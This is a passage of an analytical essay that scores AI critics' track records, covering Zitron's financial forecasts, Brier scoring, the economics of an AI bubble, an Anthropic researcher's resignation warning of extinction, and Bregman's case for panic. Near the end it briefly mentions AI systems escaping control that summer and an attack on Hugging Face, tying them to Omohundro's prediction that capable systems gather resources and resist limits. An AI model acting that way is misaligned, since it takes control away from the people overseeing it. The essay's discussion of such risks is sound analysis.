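| Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that its chief executive should lose his job | Gemini reached 750 million |
| Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, had no realistic buyer | It sold for $60 billion |
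| Generative AI was peaking, if it hadn't already peaked (summer 2024) | Progress sped up, and the price of GPT-4's level of ability fell about a thousandfold |

Luu left out predictions that could hardly fail. Zitron once wrote that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money. Including such statements would distort a score. Suppose someone makes 100 predictions, all at 99%, and 90 of them are near-certainties that come true. The other ten are bold and fail. The Brier score is

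$$\frac{90 \times 0.01^2 + 10 \times 0.99^2}{100} \approx 0.098$$

which looks better than the imaginary housing official's 0.16, although every prediction that anyone cared about was wrong.

Luu also criticised Zitron's arithmetic. The journalist Timothy B. Lee checked a spreadsheet in which Zitron estimated Anthropic's 2025 revenue, and found that it counted ten days in March twice and treated two months as one. Luu admits that his own post almost certainly contains mistakes, and he corrected one that a reader pointed out. He plainly dislikes Zitron's writing, which may have affected his judgment in doubtful cases, but the examples in the table don't depend on it.

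None of this shows that AI is a sound investment. Investors in the late 1990s were right that the internet would matter and still lost their money on companies like Pets.com. Houses were as useful in 2009 as in 2006, but much cheaper. As Luu points out, an AI crash would not make the models less capable, so Zitron's claims about money and his claims about ability need separate tests.

Rapid progress may make the financial problem worse, because the faster models improve, the less time each has to pay for itself. According to The Argument, Epoch AI found that OpenAI made money from running GPT-5, but not enough to recover the cost of developing it before the next generation replaced it. American programmers and software testers earn about $250 billion a year in total, while technology companies were on track to invest at least $650 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026. Even if AI companies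 earned as much as all those salaries, they would need several other markets of that size to justify continued spending at this rate.

In 2024, Ed Zitron argued correctly that AI would have to get much better to become profitable, but he wrongly predicted that it wouldn't. By 2026, according to The Argument, he had moved on to accusing the companies of fraud. He suggested that OpenAI counted free use as revenue, though he conceded that he had no proof. He also complained that the companies were building too many data centres and that the data centres weren't getting built, although failing to build them would reduce the damage from overbuilding.

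His 2025 list is still useful because readers can check it. If OpenAI, Anthropic and their main suppliers are all still in business and still spending in March 2027, his forecast will have been wrong. Part of it already looks wrong, since he thought going public would be nearly impossible for either company and Anthropic has filed to do so. Even if his forecast fails, the broader claim that AI shares are too expensive could still be true. Readers can judge that claim partly by whether a leading company recovers the full cost of a model before replacing it.

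### Insiders who leave

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, aged 27, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduces his first post, which drew 169 million views within about a week.

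Coxon's statement about what his colleagues believed describes the present, like the documents that a whistleblower gave reporters about Wirecard. An outsider can't easily learn what engineers say to each other at work. Several people quickly backed him up. Hubinger said that Coxon was correct, Anna Wang of Anthropic called the belief a common sentiment among her peers, and Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, agreed. But staff who disagreed had little reason to reply in public, so the replies can't show how common the belief is. An anonymous survey of all the researchers at the main companies could, and if few of them saw a serious chance of extinction, that would count against Coxon's account.

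Coxon's warning about extinction is a forecast, and his job helps him much less here. The political scientist Ian Bremmer said he was surprised that Coxon could reach such a definite conclusion "after six weeks on the job". Coxon's three years in the field are a fair answer, but training models doesn't give anyone practice at predicting the end of civilisation. Eminence doesn't guarantee steady judgment either. Hinton has called a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years reasonable, and in April 2024 he put the risk above 50%.

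Coxon's resignation is hard to square with some people's claim that the warnings were marketing. So is a remark by Drake Thomas of Anthropic, who said he would give up his shares in the company for a one per cent better chance of surviving, though Zeteo's editors wondered whether he would still say so after the shares went on sale. But sincere warnings can still be wrong, as Ackman's bet against Herbalife showed.

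Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, criticised Coxon for not explaining what anyone should do. A remedy would have made his posts more useful, but the lack of one doesn't make his claims less accurate. Markopolos's arithmetic on Madoff would have been correct even if he had had no plan for the investors.

### How the four groups score

The signs that separated earlier critics who were right from those who were wrong can be applied more fairly to today's AI dissenters, because the outcome is still unknown and so hindsight can't influence the ratings. The ratings are still judgments, and they cover only a few leading people in each group.

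| Sign | Halt AI | Ordinary technology | Present harms | Financial bubble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data that others can check | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Stated mechanism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stated result that would refute the claim | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Rejects other alarms | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Open correction among members | Yes | ? | ? | No |
| Specialists join over time | Partly | Led by specialists | Led by specialists | Partly |
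| Reason why the experts would err | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Answers the best critics | Partly | Partly | No | No |

Zitron does worst on the signs that best separated critics who were right from those who were wrong in the earlier cases. He has mostly answered capable critics by changing the subject. The halt group gets a "partly" for attracting specialists because Hinton and Bengio came to share its worry but not its near-certainty. It also gets a "partly" for rejecting other alarms because Soares says he is not "an AI job apocalypse guy", but the young Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity. The present-harms group scores poorly on answering its best critics because it objects to the framing of their forecasts, which doesn't answer them. This counts against its case on extinction but not against Gebru's measurements, which don't depend on that debate.

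### Should people follow the better track record?

The historian Rutger Bregman used to believe Zitron. When he met young researchers who had devoted their careers to the danger of rogue AI, he thought they were wasting their talent. In *Yes, you should panic about AI* (Bregman, November 2026), he asked readers to imagine two groups of experts, one that says reasonable things and has been wrong for over a decade, and another that says things that sound insane and has been right. He thinks people should listen to the second group.

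The evidence supports Bregman on the pace of progress, since Todd found that almost everyone except company leaders had underestimated it. But Bregman sorted people into groups when much of the outcome was already known, so he was selecting by outcome. His second group's record looks less impressive if it includes Yudkowsky's claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", which The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) recalls. The reviewer fairly adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right.

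Bregman also writes that the world is running five months ahead of the group's scariest predictions. The figure matches the November estimate by the "AI 2027" team, but that estimate covered only how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In August, the same team had judged that overall progress was behind its scenario. The five-month figure also doesn't apply to the scariest prediction in that circle, which is that everyone dies.

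Many people belong to neither group. Narayanan and Kapoor never called AI a hoax, and plenty of accurate forecasters of AI progress think extinction unlikely. A reader who follows whole groups has to accept Zitron's analysis of AI companies' finances along with his errors about what AI can do, or reject both. It is more sensible to compare records on each claim.

Foster (2026) argues in *Do we really need to panic about AI?* that Bregman's closing advice to call representatives, protest, donate and talk to others is absurdly mild for a threat of armageddon. This charge of inconsistency would be stronger if Bregman had claimed that doom was certain, but someone who thinks the risk is 10% can sensibly call a representative.

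### From capabilities to extinction

A good record on capabilities does bear on extinction, in a limited way. Suppose, for simplicity, that AI can cause extinction only if it soon becomes far more capable than people. Then

$$P(\text{extinction}) = P(\text{rapid advance}) \times P(\text{extinction} \mid \text{rapid advance})$$

where the last term is the chance of extinction if the advance happens. The table uses made-up numbers for someone who thought a rapid advance had a 10% chance and, after seeing the forecasters' record, now thinks it has a 90% chance.

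| Chance of extinction if AI advances rapidly | Total risk before | Total risk after |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| 20% | 2% | 18% |
| 95% | 9.5% | 85.5% |

The total risk rises ninefold in every row. Anyone who felt safe because they expected AI to fizzle out has lost that reason and should worry considerably more, as Bregman does. But the record provides no evidence about which row is correct, which is what Soares, Hubinger and the superforecasters disagree about.

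The record could also matter indirectly if people who forecast AI well have better judgment in general. The evidence suggests this effect is small. In the 2022 tournament, the more accurate participants were not clearly more or less worried about long-term risks than the others. Skill at forecasting AI also doesn't seem to carry over to investing, which requires predicting what people will pay for the technology and when. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, became famous in 2024 for forecasting very fast AI progress and then started an investment fund. According to a CNBC report that nightsky81 (2026) summarised on LessWrong, heavy losses forced the fund to sell its public shares in July 2026.

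Forecasts of how AI systems will behave bear more directly on extinction risk than forecasts of how fast they will improve. Omohundro predicted that capable systems would gather resources and resist limits, which is one of the steps in the extinction argument. The summer's escapes are therefore better evidence for the pessimists than any number of correct forecasts about mathematics. Even so, the worried specialists and sceptics who debated each other in 2023 expected such evidence to close very little of the gap between them.

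Soares and Narayanan could each forecast how many incidents as serious as the Hugging Face attack will happen in 2027, how long each will last before someone stops it, and whether such incidents will become harder to stop. Their forecasts could be scored by January 2028.
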